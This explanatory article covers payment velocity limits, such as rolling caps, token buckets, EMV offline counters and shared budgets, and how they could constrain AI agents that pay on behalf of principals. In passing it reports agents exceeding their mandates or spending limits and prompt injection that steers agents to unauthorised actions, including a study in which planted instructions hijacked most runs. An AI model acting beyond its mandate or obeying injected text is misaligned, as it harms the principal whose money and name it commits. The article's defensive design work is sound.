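# Payment velocity limits as a model for limiting how fast AI agents act

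## What velocity limits do in payments, and why AI agents raise the question

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of transactions within a stated time. For example, a debit card might allow $500 of purchases a day, or five purchases a day at any price. Banks and card companies have long used these limits to slow down thieves and help customers keep to a budget. The limits have recently drawn interest as a way to control AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as paying, ordering or sending messages. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and whose money or name it commits. In 2026 agents began to shop with ordinary people's cards, and they can act much faster than a principal can monitor them. A cap per hour or per day seems a natural answer, though banks designed theirs mostly for human customers.

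### One payment, from the shop to the issuer

When a customer buys a $60 kettle online, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its own bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer, the bank or company that provides the customer's card. The issuer approves or declines each payment in real time, a decision called authorization. The answer goes back along the same route and reaches the shop within a few seconds. The shop collects the money later, in a separate step called clearing.

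In those few seconds, the issuer checks whether the card is valid, whether there is enough money or credit, and whether the payment resembles fraud. It also checks the payment against velocity limits. *Velocity controls*, the US bank Cross River's documentation for companies that build card programmes on its systems, describes where this check falls in the bank's process. Cross River first applies authorization controls, which can refuse a whole type of transaction, to the account and then to the card. It then applies velocity limits in the same order. A payment has to pass all four checks.

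Suppose the kettle buyer's card has a limit of $500 in any 24 hours, and she has already spent $460 since yesterday. The card is valid, the account has plenty of money and the shop is reputable, but the $60 kettle would bring her total to $520, so the issuer declines the payment. Cross River counts only approved payments, so her total stays at $460 and she could still buy a $40 toaster. If a shop reverses one of her earlier payments, the total drops.

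Velocity limits are blunt, but they are useful even to issuers with statistical fraud models, partly because the usual methods don't work well for every account. Card companies usually screen applicants by credit score and then score each transaction, often by comparing it with the account's past behaviour. But a prepaid card involves no credit, and an account with few transactions has little past behaviour to compare against. Visa's *Fraud and Compliance Management* includes velocity rules among the tools that can add to or replace the usual methods in such cases. A card that someone opened last week for an AI agent would be a fairly good example.

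### How repeated fraud adds up

A thief with working card details has little reason to stop at one purchase. If a $40 grocery order went through, another probably will too. The problem is the repeated orders, each of which looks like an ordinary grocery purchase on its own.

The arithmetic is simple. Let a be the average purchase, r the number of purchases an hour and T the hours until someone stops the card. The loss is then

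L = a × r × T

The thief chooses the amount of each purchase, a, and the number of purchases per hour, r. The length of the theft in hours, T, depends on when somebody notices, which the issuer doesn't control either. At $40 a purchase and six purchases an hour, a theft that runs for 60 hours costs $14,400.

A cap of V dollars in any 24 hours limits the loss to V multiplied by T/24, with T/24 rounded up to a whole number, however fast the thief works. With V at $500 and the same 60 hours, the maximum loss is 3 × $500, or $1,500. The issuer doesn't have to judge whether any particular payment is suspicious for the cap to work. The thief may well get less than the maximum, because the cardholder's own purchases count toward the same cap.

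Because the thief and the cardholder share the allowance, the rule can also block the cardholder. Once the thief has spent the $500, the cardholder's payment at the pharmacy fails too. A legitimate transaction that a rule stops or delays is a false positive. A daily cap keeps each day's loss small until someone notices the fraud, but it doesn't end the fraud. A thief who goes unnoticed for a month could still take $500 a day, about $15,000 in all.

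### Budgets and fraud are separate jobs

Cross River describes these limits primarily as a way for cardholders to control their own spending, with smaller fraud losses as a secondary benefit. Visa lists velocity rules among its fraud and compliance tools. The same counter can serve both purposes, but a setting that works well for controlling spending may work badly for limiting fraud.

One of Cross River's examples is a teenager's debit card limited to $50 and three purchases a day. When the card declines a fourth purchase, the limit is working as the family intended. Cardholders hope never to reach a fraud limit, so it should be set above their ordinary spending, and any legitimate payment it blocks is a mistake. For most adults, $50 a day would be frustratingly low. A limit of $5,000 a day might reduce the loss from a theft, but it would not help someone trying to spend less on clothes.

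The two jobs are harder to tell apart with an AI agent. If an agent misreads a confirmation page and orders four printers when its principal wanted one, nobody has stolen anything. To identify the error, one has to check the mandate, the recorded permission that says what an agent may do, up to what amount and until when. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists breaches of the mandate among the banks' worries, including agents that exceed spending limits or change who receives a payment. It also lists prompt injection, in which a fraudster could steal through the customer's own agent by feeding it text that changes what it does.

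The card industry is still working out how to record a mandate. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, released a draft framework for agent payments (EMVCo, 2026). A central problem it addresses is how to establish that a consumer delegated authority to an agent, especially when the consumer's intent has to hold over time rather than for one purchase.

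An amount in an agent's mandate isn't automatically a velocity limit. JPMorgan Chase and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card have tested a simulated currency exchange in which a Hyundai Card agent requested the trade to keep enough euros in its account. In CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, JPMorgan's Wee Kee Toh gives the example of an agent with authority for up to $5 million. The system would automatically reject its requests above that amount. If the $5 million applies to each request, ten requests for $4 million each would all pass. Only a cap on the total over a stated period would stop them.

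### The time to look

After a payment has gone through, people rely on slower protections: alerts from the bank's app, monthly statements, disputes with the issuer, and refunds from the shop. Each depends on somebody checking the payment while something can still be done about it. The review time is the time in which a principal can notice an action and stop or undo it.

A person shopping for herself hardly needs any, since she was there when she pressed the button. An agent may work all night. Say that a faulty agent makes one $1 payment every second, and that its principal doesn't look at the account between eight in the evening and eight in the morning:

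$1 × 3,600 seconds × 12 hours = $43,200

Alerts wouldn't have helped the principal, who would have been asleep while all 43,200 arrived. A limit of $500 in any 24 hours would have stopped the agent after 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. A limit of five payments a day would have stopped it after five seconds, but would also have stopped an agent that had a good reason to make six.

One payment a second is not realistic for consumer shopping in 2026, but it may become realistic for other uses. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, discusses whether payment systems should support more frequent and smaller transactions. An agent could spend the same $43,200 at a much slower pace, because the damage depends mostly on how long it goes unwatched. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*,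 relays Meta's statement that purchases through its assistant Muse averaged over $200. At $200 each, 216 purchases would reach that total. Spread over the twelve hours, that is one purchase every three minutes and twenty seconds, which a determined human shopper could almost match.

Disputing a charge may also help a principal less than it helps the victim of an ordinary card theft. Mint reported in a *Wall Street Journal* article of November 2026 that credit cards protect users against fraud, but banks don't view authorized charges the same way. Some bank executives said in the article that their banks plan to treat letting an agent shop like handing the card to a relative or friend. JPMorgan's new digital services agreement, in force from January 2027, goes further for account access. According to The National Law Review, a customer who gives an agent access under the agreement authorizes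 everything the agent does. Under a term like that, a customer with four printers may have a problem with the agent's maker or the shop, but will struggle to call the charge unauthorized.

Mistaken payments are easier to catch and correct than many other agent actions because payments come with statements and refunds. An agent that sends 400 emails to a firm's clients overnight can damage the firm's reputation in a way that no card issuer can reverse.

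### Agent payments in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, AI agents were making purchases with consumers' cards, in small numbers. Mint reported that assistants including Muse and Instinct had become able to make purchases in the preceding weeks. Agents could use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the cardholder enabled it. JPMorgan, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, was blocking agents to which customers had given their card details. Executives at other large banks doubted that they could reliably detect such agents.

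Some payment executives said they were already seeing more returns with AI agents than with human shoppers, and more fraud, such as when agents bought from fake online stores that never delivered. The executives gave no figures and have a financial interest, so their early impressions are weak evidence so far. Consumers also seem wary. A survey cited in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) found that half of Americans had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay.

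Several of the new payment methods already include some limits. Visa and Mastercard supply "agentic tokens", which stand in for the card number and can carry the customer's limits on purchase amounts. The payments company Stripe has used one-time virtual cards, each worth exactly one purchase. These protect the customer's real card number and fix the size of a purchase, but on their own they don't stop an agent from making 216 of them. Walmart planned to open agent profiles with spending limits in November, according to *Kanadische Banken sperren KI-Agenten*, published by the German trade site etailment.

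Bank accounts are another story. In the space of a week in October 2026, several of the largest US financial firms came out against outside agents that log in with a customer's password:

- JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not allow outside agents to act inside customer accounts.
- Charles Schwab's chief executive said on 16 October that the firm was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to move client money, 10 to 20 times a week.
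- Citigroup said the same day that it does not let third-party agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms.
- Wells Fargo chose not to block them. It rewrote its terms, effective 24 November, so that customers use agents at their own risk and every transaction an agent starts counts as authorized.

The National Law Review, which compiled these measures, notes that all four banks still let customers share read-only data, such as balances, through approved connectors. Reports differ on whether Bank of America restricts agents. Some say it does, but etailment describes an email that warns customers not to share their passwords and doesn't block anything. The bank's chief executive wants a human to authorize money leaving an account. In late October, Canada's five big banks also blocked agents, restricted them or declined to support them.

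The banks have a sound technical reason. Their systems treat an agent that logs in with a customer's password as the customer. The agent gets all of the customer's permissions and has no limits of its own, so the bank can't cap the agent without capping the customer too. The banks also have a commercial reason, because agents could move idle cash to accounts that pay better interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

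There is little evidence of harm so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes reports of agents that phoned bank call centres or seemed to act without instructions, but those reports don't show widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley blocked third-party agents even though, according to a source familiar with the bank, it had not seen any rogue ones on its systems. Still, in November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, put autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier of a new framework for its examiners.

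On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for agent purchases, covering transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. They reported that consumers fear an agent may buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and don't know whom to turn to if it does. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reported that the banks also called for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would show afterwards whether an agent had kept to its mandate, but it wouldn't by itself slow the agent down.

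The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), even though they cover purchases that an agent completes after one initial instruction, with no later check by the customer. A further paper on how to put the principles into practice is due, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

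In the meantime, someone has to set the limits, whether a parent with a shopping assistant or a finance manager whose firm's agent pays suppliers. An auditor may then have to judge whether the manager's limits are any good. All of them need to consider which actions to count, over what period, how high to set the limits, and which of the banks' rules to borrow. They also need a plan for when the agent reaches a limit, which may happen at three in the morning with a payment that keeps the firm's website online. The limits have to be kept where the agent can't change them, and tested before a real fault occurs.

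## Choosing what to count, for whom and over what period

A velocity limit combines four choices: whose activity to count, what to count, over what period, and which transactions to include. One example in Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules*, written for businesses that issue cards through the US company Lithic, restricts each card to $400 a day in cash-machine withdrawals. The rule adds up money separately for each card over a calendar day, and a filter restricts the total to cash-machine withdrawals. Changing any of the four choices can make the same $400 limit much tighter or looser.

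### Whose activity to count

Lithic can count by card or by account. With a limit of $500 a day on each card, an account with four cards can spend $2,000 a day. If the limit is on the account instead, the four cards share $500 a day.

Some processors can count much more broadly. Adyen, a Dutch payments company, lists five levels in *Use transaction rules* (2019), from a single card up to every card that a business has issued through Adyen. One rule in its *Examples of transaction rules* declines payments once a business's cards have together spent €2,000 in the last 12 hours. That would contain a fraud spread in small amounts over hundreds of cards, but a few busy cardholders could also use up everyone else's allowance.

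If the counter belongs to a single card, a replacement card starts at zero, so the cardholder can spend more than the limit intended. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, Stripe carries a card's limits over to its replacement and applies a cardholder's limit across all of that person's cards.

A business can also count by payee. Marqeta, another card-issuing platform, lets its customers cap spending at a single merchant. This cap helps when an agent keeps paying the same merchant by mistake, for example by settling one invoice five times.

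### Counting payments, money or failures

A count cap limits the number of transactions in a period, and a value cap limits their total value. Many rules use both. An example in *Velocity Control Design*, a guide from the US payments processor Galileo, allows up to $600 a day from domestic cash machines in no more than three withdrawals. If an agent's shopping card had only a $600 value cap, the agent could place 600 orders of $1, which would involve little money but leave someone to deal with 600 parcels.

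Payment systems differ in whether their limits count failed attempts. Cross River's counters rise only when the bank approves a payment, while Marqeta lets a business apply a control either to approved transactions or only to declined ones. A long run of declined payments usually means that something is wrong. A thief may be guessing card details, or an agent may be stuck in a loop, retrying an expired card. A value cap won't stop the stuck agent, because declined payments move no money and so add nothing to the total.

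It's better to give failed attempts their own counter. If they used up the same allowance as real purchases, anyone who knew the card number could lock out the cardholder just by making payments that fail.

It is also easy to count the same money twice. When a shopper pays $500 by card and takes $100 of it as cash back, Galileo records the $100 once within the payment and once as cashback. A limit that covered both categories would count $600, so Galileo advises against creating one. An agent system could similarly double-count a purchase if an agent and its helper both logged it.

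### Filters

Card networks give each business a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of goods or services it sells. Issuers use this code, and often the business's country, to decide which transactions a rule should count. One of Adyen's examples allows ten fuel purchases a month in the US and Canada, up to $500 in total. This requires two rules, one for the number of purchases and one for the total spent.

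A spending limit on certain categories doesn't restrict spending in any others. Stripe shows how to set a $40 weekly limit on fast food, but a card with only that limit could still buy $4,000 of furniture. To prevent furniture purchases, a business has to block that category or list the ones it allows. An overall cap across all categories is also worth having.

The overall cap can also block purchases that the category limits would allow. In one of Galileo's examples, a card has weekly limits of $300 for fuel, $1,500 for airlines, $1,000 for hotels and $500 for restaurants. These add up to $3,300, but the overall weekly limit is $2,000. A traveller who has spent $1,500 on a flight and $500 on a hotel can't use the card for dinner that week, even though the restaurant allowance is untouched.

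### The midnight problem

A fixed window restarts at a set time, such as midnight, while a rolling window always covers a period ending now, such as the last 24 hours. A fixed window can let through twice the limit in a short time, because the full limit can be used just before the restart and again just after it.

Stripe gives new cards a limit of $500 a day unless the business sets its own, and the limit resets at midnight UTC. An agent could therefore spend $1,000 in three minutes without breaking the limit, by spending $500 at 23:58 and another $500 at 00:01. Under a rolling limit of $500 in any 24 hours, the agent couldn't spend more until 24 hours after the first purchase.

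An agent that reaches its daily cap at ten in the evening and retries once a minute will start spending again just after midnight, even if nobody planned it.

The two kinds of window still differ over longer periods, though the difference matters less. A calendar-day cap can let through one more day's allowance than a rolling cap if spending begins just before midnight. The 60-hour theft that a rolling $500 cap limited to $1,500 could therefore cost $2,000 under a calendar-day cap.

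The time zone used to set midnight also depends on the company. Stripe, Highnote and Marqeta start the day at midnight UTC. In New York in winter that is 7 p.m., so a cardholder's limit may restart in the middle of an evening's shopping. Lithic uses midnight US Eastern time, and Galileo uses its own system time.

The names of these periods can also mislead. Cross River defines a "day" as the last 24 hours. Adyen calls an interval "sliding" if it looks back from the current payment and "rolling" if it restarts on a schedule, so someone who asks Adyen for a rolling limit may get one that resets at fixed times.

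Rolling windows produce some odd false positives. Suppose an agent places a $400 grocery order every Friday at 10:00, under a cap of $500 in any seven days. One week it orders at 9:00. The previous order is six days and 23 hours old, so the total would be $800 and the payment fails. Under a calendar-week cap, the hour wouldn't matter. The agent could wait an hour and try again, or the principal could shorten the window to six and a half days. A rolling allowance is also harder for people to follow, because it comes back in pieces as old payments drop out of the window.

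A lifetime cap never restarts. Cross River gives the example of a card with limits of $500 a day and $1,000 in total, which stops working permanently once spending reaches $1,000. The start date also needs checking, because the lifetime limit in Wise's *Card controls* runs from the creation of the card, while Marqeta's counts only transactions made after the business created the control.

Lifetime caps suit an agent with a single job. If the mandate is to buy one printer, a lifetime cap of one order would stop the agent from placing a second. It wouldn't stop one order for four printers, so the mandate also needs a value cap.

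### Keeping a rolling total

To apply a $500 cap over any 24 hours, an issuer could proceed as follows.

1. When a request arrives, convert the amount into the account's currency and check whether the rule's filter covers it.
2. Drop every payment approved 24 hours ago or longer from the list.
3. Add up the payments that remain, including pending ones, which the issuer has approved but the shop hasn't yet collected.
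4. Add the new amount. If the result is above $500, decline the payment and leave the list as it was. Otherwise approve the payment and add it to the list with the time.
5. If a shop reverses a payment, remove that payment from the list.
6. When the shop collects the money, don't count the payment again.

Here is how the total might change over a day or so:

| Time | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|
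| Monday 10:00 | Issuer approves a $200 train ticket | $200 |
| Monday 15:00 | Issuer approves a $180 hotel booking | $380 |
| Monday 18:00 | Issuer declines a $150 order, which would make $530 | $380 |
| Monday 19:00 | Hotel reverses the $180 | $200 |
| Monday 19:05 | Issuer approves the $150 order | $350 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The train ticket drops out | $150 |

Step 5 works only if the original payment is still in the total when the reversal arrives. If the hotel had waited until Wednesday to reverse the booking, the $180 would already have dropped out of the total, and subtracting it then would give the cardholder $180 of extra allowance. Galileo's *Crediting Cardholder Accounts* describes a similar rule for fixed windows, in which a reversal restores the limit only if it comes in the same period as the payment.

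Companies differ on whether a reversed payment should free up room under a spending limit. Cross River subtracts reversals from the running total, while at Highnote neither refunds nor reversals reduce it. Under Highnote's approach, if an agent booked a refundable $180 hotel room, then found a better one and cancelled the first, both bookings would count toward its limit. But if refunds restored the allowance immediately, an agent could buy and return things all day on the same $500. A reasonable compromise would be to restore the money but still count the cancelled booking as one of the day's purchases.

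Pending amounts can be wrong as well. A fuel pump asks for approval before anyone knows how much fuel the driver will take. Marqeta's standard settings change a $1 fuel-pump request to $100, and a hotel approval can stay pending for 30 days. The final bill may still exceed the approved amount and push spending past the limit, according to Marqeta's *Controlling spending*. Stripe says late tips and fees can also push spending past a limit. A cap on approved payments is therefore only approximate, particularly for an agent that books travel.

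### The token bucket

A rolling $500 cap still lets an agent spend the whole $500 in one second. Network engineers often control bursts of traffic with a token bucket, a method that also works for money. The bucket starts with b dollars and refills steadily at r dollars an hour, but never holds more than b. A payment goes through only if the bucket holds enough to cover it, and the amount then comes out of the bucket.

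Over any period of t hours, the agent can spend at most

b + rt

In a period of length t, the agent can use at most b + rt tokens, because the bucket holds at most b at the start and gains at most rt during the period.

Let b be $100 and let the bucket refill at $400 a day, or about $16.67 an hour. The most the agent can spend in any 24 hours is $100 + $400 = $500, the same as with the rolling cap. Over shorter periods the bucket is much stricter:

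| Length of the spending | $500 per calendar day | $500 in any 24 hours | Bucket of $100, refilling at $400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1,000 | $500 | $101 |
| 12 hours | $1,000 | $500 | $300 |
| 24 hours | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 60 hours | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,100 |

The drawback is that an agent with a $100 bucket can never buy a $300 train ticket, however long it waits. A larger b would allow the purchase but also a larger burst. A bucket works better for an agent that makes many small payments of similar size, such as one that pays for data by the request, than for one that does a family's shopping.

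A refilling allowance also works well for actions that cost nothing. An allowance of five emails, with one more added every ten minutes, lets an agent answer a few messages at once but limits it to 11 in any hour. The software has to store only the current level and the time of the last update, whereas a rolling total requires a list of recent actions.

### Chip cards that can't reach the issuer

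All of these methods assume that somebody can look up the total before each payment, but chip cards sometimes have to work without that lookup. A card terminal on a plane or at a market stall may have no connection to the issuer, and it may approve small payments offline. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3* (2022) sets out how the terminal can keep these payments from accumulating.

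The chip stores a running count of its transactions and the value of that count at the last online payment. The terminal subtracts the second from the first and compares the difference with two limits set by the issuer. Once the difference is above the lower limit, the issuer wants the next payment to go online. If the terminal can't connect, it may still approve payments offline until the difference passes the upper limit. After that, the issuer may want the terminal to refuse any payment it can't send online.

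With a lower limit of three and an upper limit of five, the terminal tries to go online from the fourth payment. If it can't connect, it can still accept the fourth and fifth payments, but it refuses the sixth. The count restarts after an online payment in which the card confirms that the reply came from the issuer.

An agent could use the same pair of limits when it can't reach its principal. Suppose a manager is on a long flight while the firm's agent pays suppliers. After ten payments without hearing from her, the agent asks her to check in. It can keep paying while it waits, but it stops after 25 payments. If each payment is limited to $40, she can lose at most $1,000 before she checks in, whether she is out of reach for ten hours or two weeks. With a daily cap of $500 instead, she could lose $7,000 in two weeks.

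Using two limits also produces fewer false positives than using one. If the principal misses a message, the agent can still make 15 more payments before it must stop. The number of payments between the two limits should depend on how long she usually takes to reply.

If the terminal can't read the counters from the chip, it treats both limits as exceeded. Likewise, an agent whose software has lost count should have to contact its principal before it pays for anything else.

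EMVCo also has terminals randomly select some payments below a set amount, the floor limit, to send online for approval. The chance of selection rises with the amount. Suppose the floor limit is $100, and the chance is 10% up to $20 and then rises evenly towards 50% at $100. A $60 payment, halfway between $20 and $100, would have a 30% chance. Any payment at or above the floor limit is a candidate for online approval. To catch a shopper who splits one large purchase into two smaller ones, the terminal may add the card's most recent payment there before it compares the total with the floor limit.

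Random checks would suit principals who see only an agent's large purchases. If a faulty agent made ten $60 payments, there is about a 97% chance that at least one would be sent to the principal for review.

### One principal, many agents

Most people have a few cards, but a firm may run hundreds of agents, and some agents can start others. If each agent has its own cap of $500 a day, ten agents can spend $5,000 a day. The principal should therefore have one overall limit, with a smaller limit for each mandate within it.

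Card issuers don't usually know which mandate a payment belongs to, but a firm can approximate a limit for each mandate with the tools it already has. It could issue one card per mandate, then set a limit on each card and another on the account. For example, the weekly limits might be $300 for an office-supplies card, $1,500 for a web-hosting card, and $1,600 for the account. Two agents that both buy office supplies would use the same card and share the $300.

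These limits add up to more than the account allows, as with the traveller who couldn't buy dinner. If the hosting agent spends its full $1,500, only $100 is left for office supplies. The firm can avoid this by raising the account limit to $1,800, but it could then lose more.

### Two requests at once

Suppose agents have spent $450 of a shared $500 limit, and two of them each request $40 at the same moment. The system looks up the total for each request and finds $450 both times. Each payment alone would bring the total to $490, so the system approves both, and the total reaches $530.

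Card systems have this problem too. Lithic says that its totals can take time to catch up, so spending may exceed the limit. Stripe says that a payment can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. This delay hardly matters for a human shopper, who rarely makes two purchases in half a minute, but an agent that paid $40 every second could make 30 payments before the first one showed up. With a $500 limit and a delay that was always 30 seconds, the system would approve 41 payments, totaling $1,640, before declining one.

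The remedy is to reserve the money before paying. The system checks the total and reserves the amount before it handles any other request. The first $40 request raises the total to $490 straight away. The second would raise it to $530, so the system refuses it. If the first payment then fails, the system releases the $40.

In *AESP*, Wang (2026) applies this to agents that pay with cryptocurrency. AESP is a protocol in which separate software checks each payment against the principal's rules and then signs it, so the agent never holds the signing key. The software keeps rolling totals for the last 24 hours and the last seven days, and a separate total for the calendar month. Wang's test settings allow 500 units of currency a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. The monthly limit alone would let an agent spend 10,000 around midnight at the end of a month, but the daily limit reduces that to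 500.

The software reserves the amount in all three totals at once before it signs a payment, and releases the reservation only if the signing fails. Once the agent has a signed payment, the amount stays in the totals even if the payment never reaches the blockchain, because the agent could still send it later. As a result, the software occasionally blocks a real payment because an abandoned one has taken up the allowance it needs.

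A firm that pays by card would need a similar rule for unanswered requests. If a shop's website crashes halfway through a purchase, the payment may or may not have gone through. It's safer to keep the reservation until the issuer confirms whether it did.

In AESP, a helper agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each payment the helper makes also counts against the parent. However many helpers an agent starts, the group can't spend more than the top agent's budget. But budgets belong to agents, not to the principal, so someone who sets up ten separate agents has ten separate budgets. Putting all ten under one parent would solve this.

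Overlapping rules are riskier in AESP than on a Stripe card, where the strictest limit applies. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. This makes it easy to add a separate permission for each supplier, but one broad policy, perhaps left over from an old project, can allow payments that stricter policies would reject. AESP also totals each currency separately, so an agent with a limit of 500 in each of three currencies can use all three limits in full.

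Wang has written the software but hasn't yet published results on how many bad payments it stops or how many good ones it delays. Wang acknowledges that the design still lets an agent spend everything left in its daily budget within seconds. The test settings allow up to 100 units a payment, so five payments could use up the full budget. A token bucket of 100 units that refilled at 400 a day would allow one 100-unit payment immediately, then make the agent wait six hours before making another of that size.

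## Deciding which payment rules suit an AI agent

A payment rule can make no sense for an agent even when the counter enforcing it works correctly. Anyone who borrows such a rule should first ask what it assumes about the payer.

### What payment rules assume

Payment rules tend to assume that customers pay at a human pace, that one person uses each card, that the person's habits stay fairly stable, and that the bank or shop can often refund a loss.

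Agents most obviously break the assumption about pace. Beery writes in *AI agents and security*, an article for Visa, that cross-border payments between businesses can take two to five days to settle, while agents in pilot projects have completed them in well under five minutes. When settlement takes days, a finance manager who notices a wrong payment the next morning may still be able to stop it.

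A cardholder can also make only so many decisions a day, whereas a firm may have fifty agents that could all make the same bad decision at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, analysed recorded runs from a public test in which attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks. For similar reasons, the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, recommends transaction limits for each agent provider as well as each account and card.

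People's spending habits usually change slowly, but an agent's can change suddenly when its maker updates the model or its principal gives it a new job.

Refunds are less dependable too. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studies agents that pay for online services through x402, a protocol in which the buyer pays first and nobody can reverse a settled payment. Some merchants also told Mint that one-time card numbers make returns harder to process. Hogan Lovells warns that payment firms could be legally required to refund customers who plausibly claim that an agent acted without their permission, but someone setting a limit shouldn't count on getting a refund that way.

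Some agents still fit these assumptions. One that reorders a family's groceries every Friday acts slowly and on a very regular schedule, so ordinary card rules would suit it fairly well.

### Seven common rules

| Rule | Verdict for agents | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Carries over | Tie it to the agreed price where there is one |
| Cap on total value | Carries over | Share one total among all the principal's agents |
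| Cap on the number of payments | Needs new numbers | Base it on the agent's workload |
| Check on the first payment to a new payee | Carries over | Compare account details with an approved list |
| Merchant filter | Carries over | List what the agent may buy |
| Too-fast-for-a-human check | Fails | Use a top speed for that agent |
| Check for departures from past behaviour | Needs new numbers | Keep a separate history for each agent |

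A cap on each payment works however fast the agent spends, and it needs no payment history. If an office agent should never spend more than $300 on paper, a $900 order is wrong no matter how quickly the agent places it. Srivastava and Paul tested fraud detectors on twenty kinds of bad payment, using simulated sessions based on real agent payments. Each agent's limit was between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending. The detectors flagged 90% of the sessions in which an agent went over its limit, and 6.5% of honest sessions.

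The cap does little against a genuine seller who overcharges. When sellers added 15% to 70% to the price, the detectors flagged only 3% of the sessions. About one honest purchase in seven also cost over 15% more than the quote. For invoices, a better test is whether the amount matches the order.

Attackers can also evade a cap on each payment by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Mohammadi simulated attackers who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below a $50,000 cap, and all of it went through. A cap on total value limits this if all the agents share it. In the same simulation, fifty purchasing agents reacted to a price rise by buying at once. Each obeyed its own cap and rate limit, but their combined losses averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 the firm could tolerate. Losses stayed within that tolerance with ten agents but reached 48 times the tolerance with a thousand. A shared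 budget kept losses within the tolerance regardless of the number of agents, but it allowed only 14% of the purchases agents proposed during the rush, and some of those it refused might have been good.

Caps on the number of payments would have to be much higher for AI agents. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, so a limit of five payments a day would typically stop an agent after it had spent less than four cents. A high count is also weak evidence of fraud. The detectors flagged 11% of the 37 sessions with an excessive number of payments and 6.5% of honest sessions, a difference that could easily be chance with so few excessive sessions. But a fixed cap doesn't have to recognise fraud to be useful. If a firm receives 20 invoices a day, an agent that has paid 60 by lunchtime should stop, whatever the reason.

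Human review can be a poor response to a flagged payment that is very small. Srivastava and Paul estimate that one review costs about $1, or 143 times the median payment. Most of their payments came from a single agent that bought cheap services, so a review would cost far less relative to the payment for a shopping agent that spends $200 at a time.

#### Payees and merchants

A check on the first payment to a new payee may be more useful for agents than for people. Visa's *Security and Trust* warns of counterfeit shops that are designed to deceive shopping agents and list prices far below the market rate. A person might be suspicious of a $90 laptop, but an agent told to find the lowest price might buy it.

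For an agent that pays suppliers, new payees are rare, so the check causes few delays. It should compare the account number with the one on file, because a fraudster can copy a supplier's name. An approved list doesn't depend on detecting suspicious behavior, whereas Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged only 6% of sessions with a substituted payee, no better than their rate for honest sessions. An agent that shops widely will often meet new payees, and a principal who has to approve every one may stop reading the requests. A low cap on the first purchase from each shop, say $50 until the goods arrive, would be less tiresome.

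Merchant filters also suit AI agents, because an agent that buys printer ink, like a person doing the same job, has no need to pay a casino. A list of permitted categories is safer than a list of banned ones, because nobody can foresee every purchase that should be blocked. The filter won't stop payments to a fraudulent seller in a permitted category, such as a fake stationery shop, so new payees still need to be checked.

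#### Speed and past behaviour

An agent may complete a checkout form in a second, retry at exact intervals and connect from a data centre. This is normal for software, but to a merchant it looks like a thief testing stolen cards. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* points out that when a merchant wrongly declines an agent's purchase, there is no disputed charge to record, so the merchant may never learn how many good orders it has lost. In Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts* (2026), Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants, says these false declines are already costing merchants revenue. The company would benefit if merchants were alarmed, so its claim needs independent support.

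*FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements reliably distinguished the two. But even a check that used these signals to identify every agent correctly wouldn't show whether a purchase was honest. Hogan Lovells also expects attackers to imitate human behaviour once merchants start to rely on such checks. It would be better to let agents identify themselves and then hold each one to a top speed that fits its job.

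Comparing an agent with its own past is more promising. Srivastava and Paul's detectors, which used thresholds fitted to each agent, flagged 89% of sessions in which spending rose gradually. But a new agent has no history, and a seller can raise prices slowly enough to change what looks normal. Combining the agent's history with the cardholder's also causes problems, because an agent's usual pace looks too fast when compared with that of someone who shops twice a week.

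Some of the usual signs of fraud are also less meaningful for agents. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), a model trained to detect fraud in agent payments relied most on the payment amount, but night-time activity also affected its scores. That would be a poor clue for an agent that buys at night. The model had more trouble detecting simulated attackers who had taken over an agent with valid credentials than those who exceeded the agent's permissions. A history check therefore works best alongside fixed caps. After a major update to the agent, the principal should start a new history and keep the caps low until enough activity has been recorded.

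### Actions without a price

An agent with no access to money can still delete a client's files or accept a bad contract. Most payment rules have a counterpart for such actions. A cap on each payment becomes a cap on the size of each action, such as the number of files deleted at once. The new-payee check becomes a check on the first email to an unfamiliar address, and the merchant filter becomes a list of folders that the agent may change.

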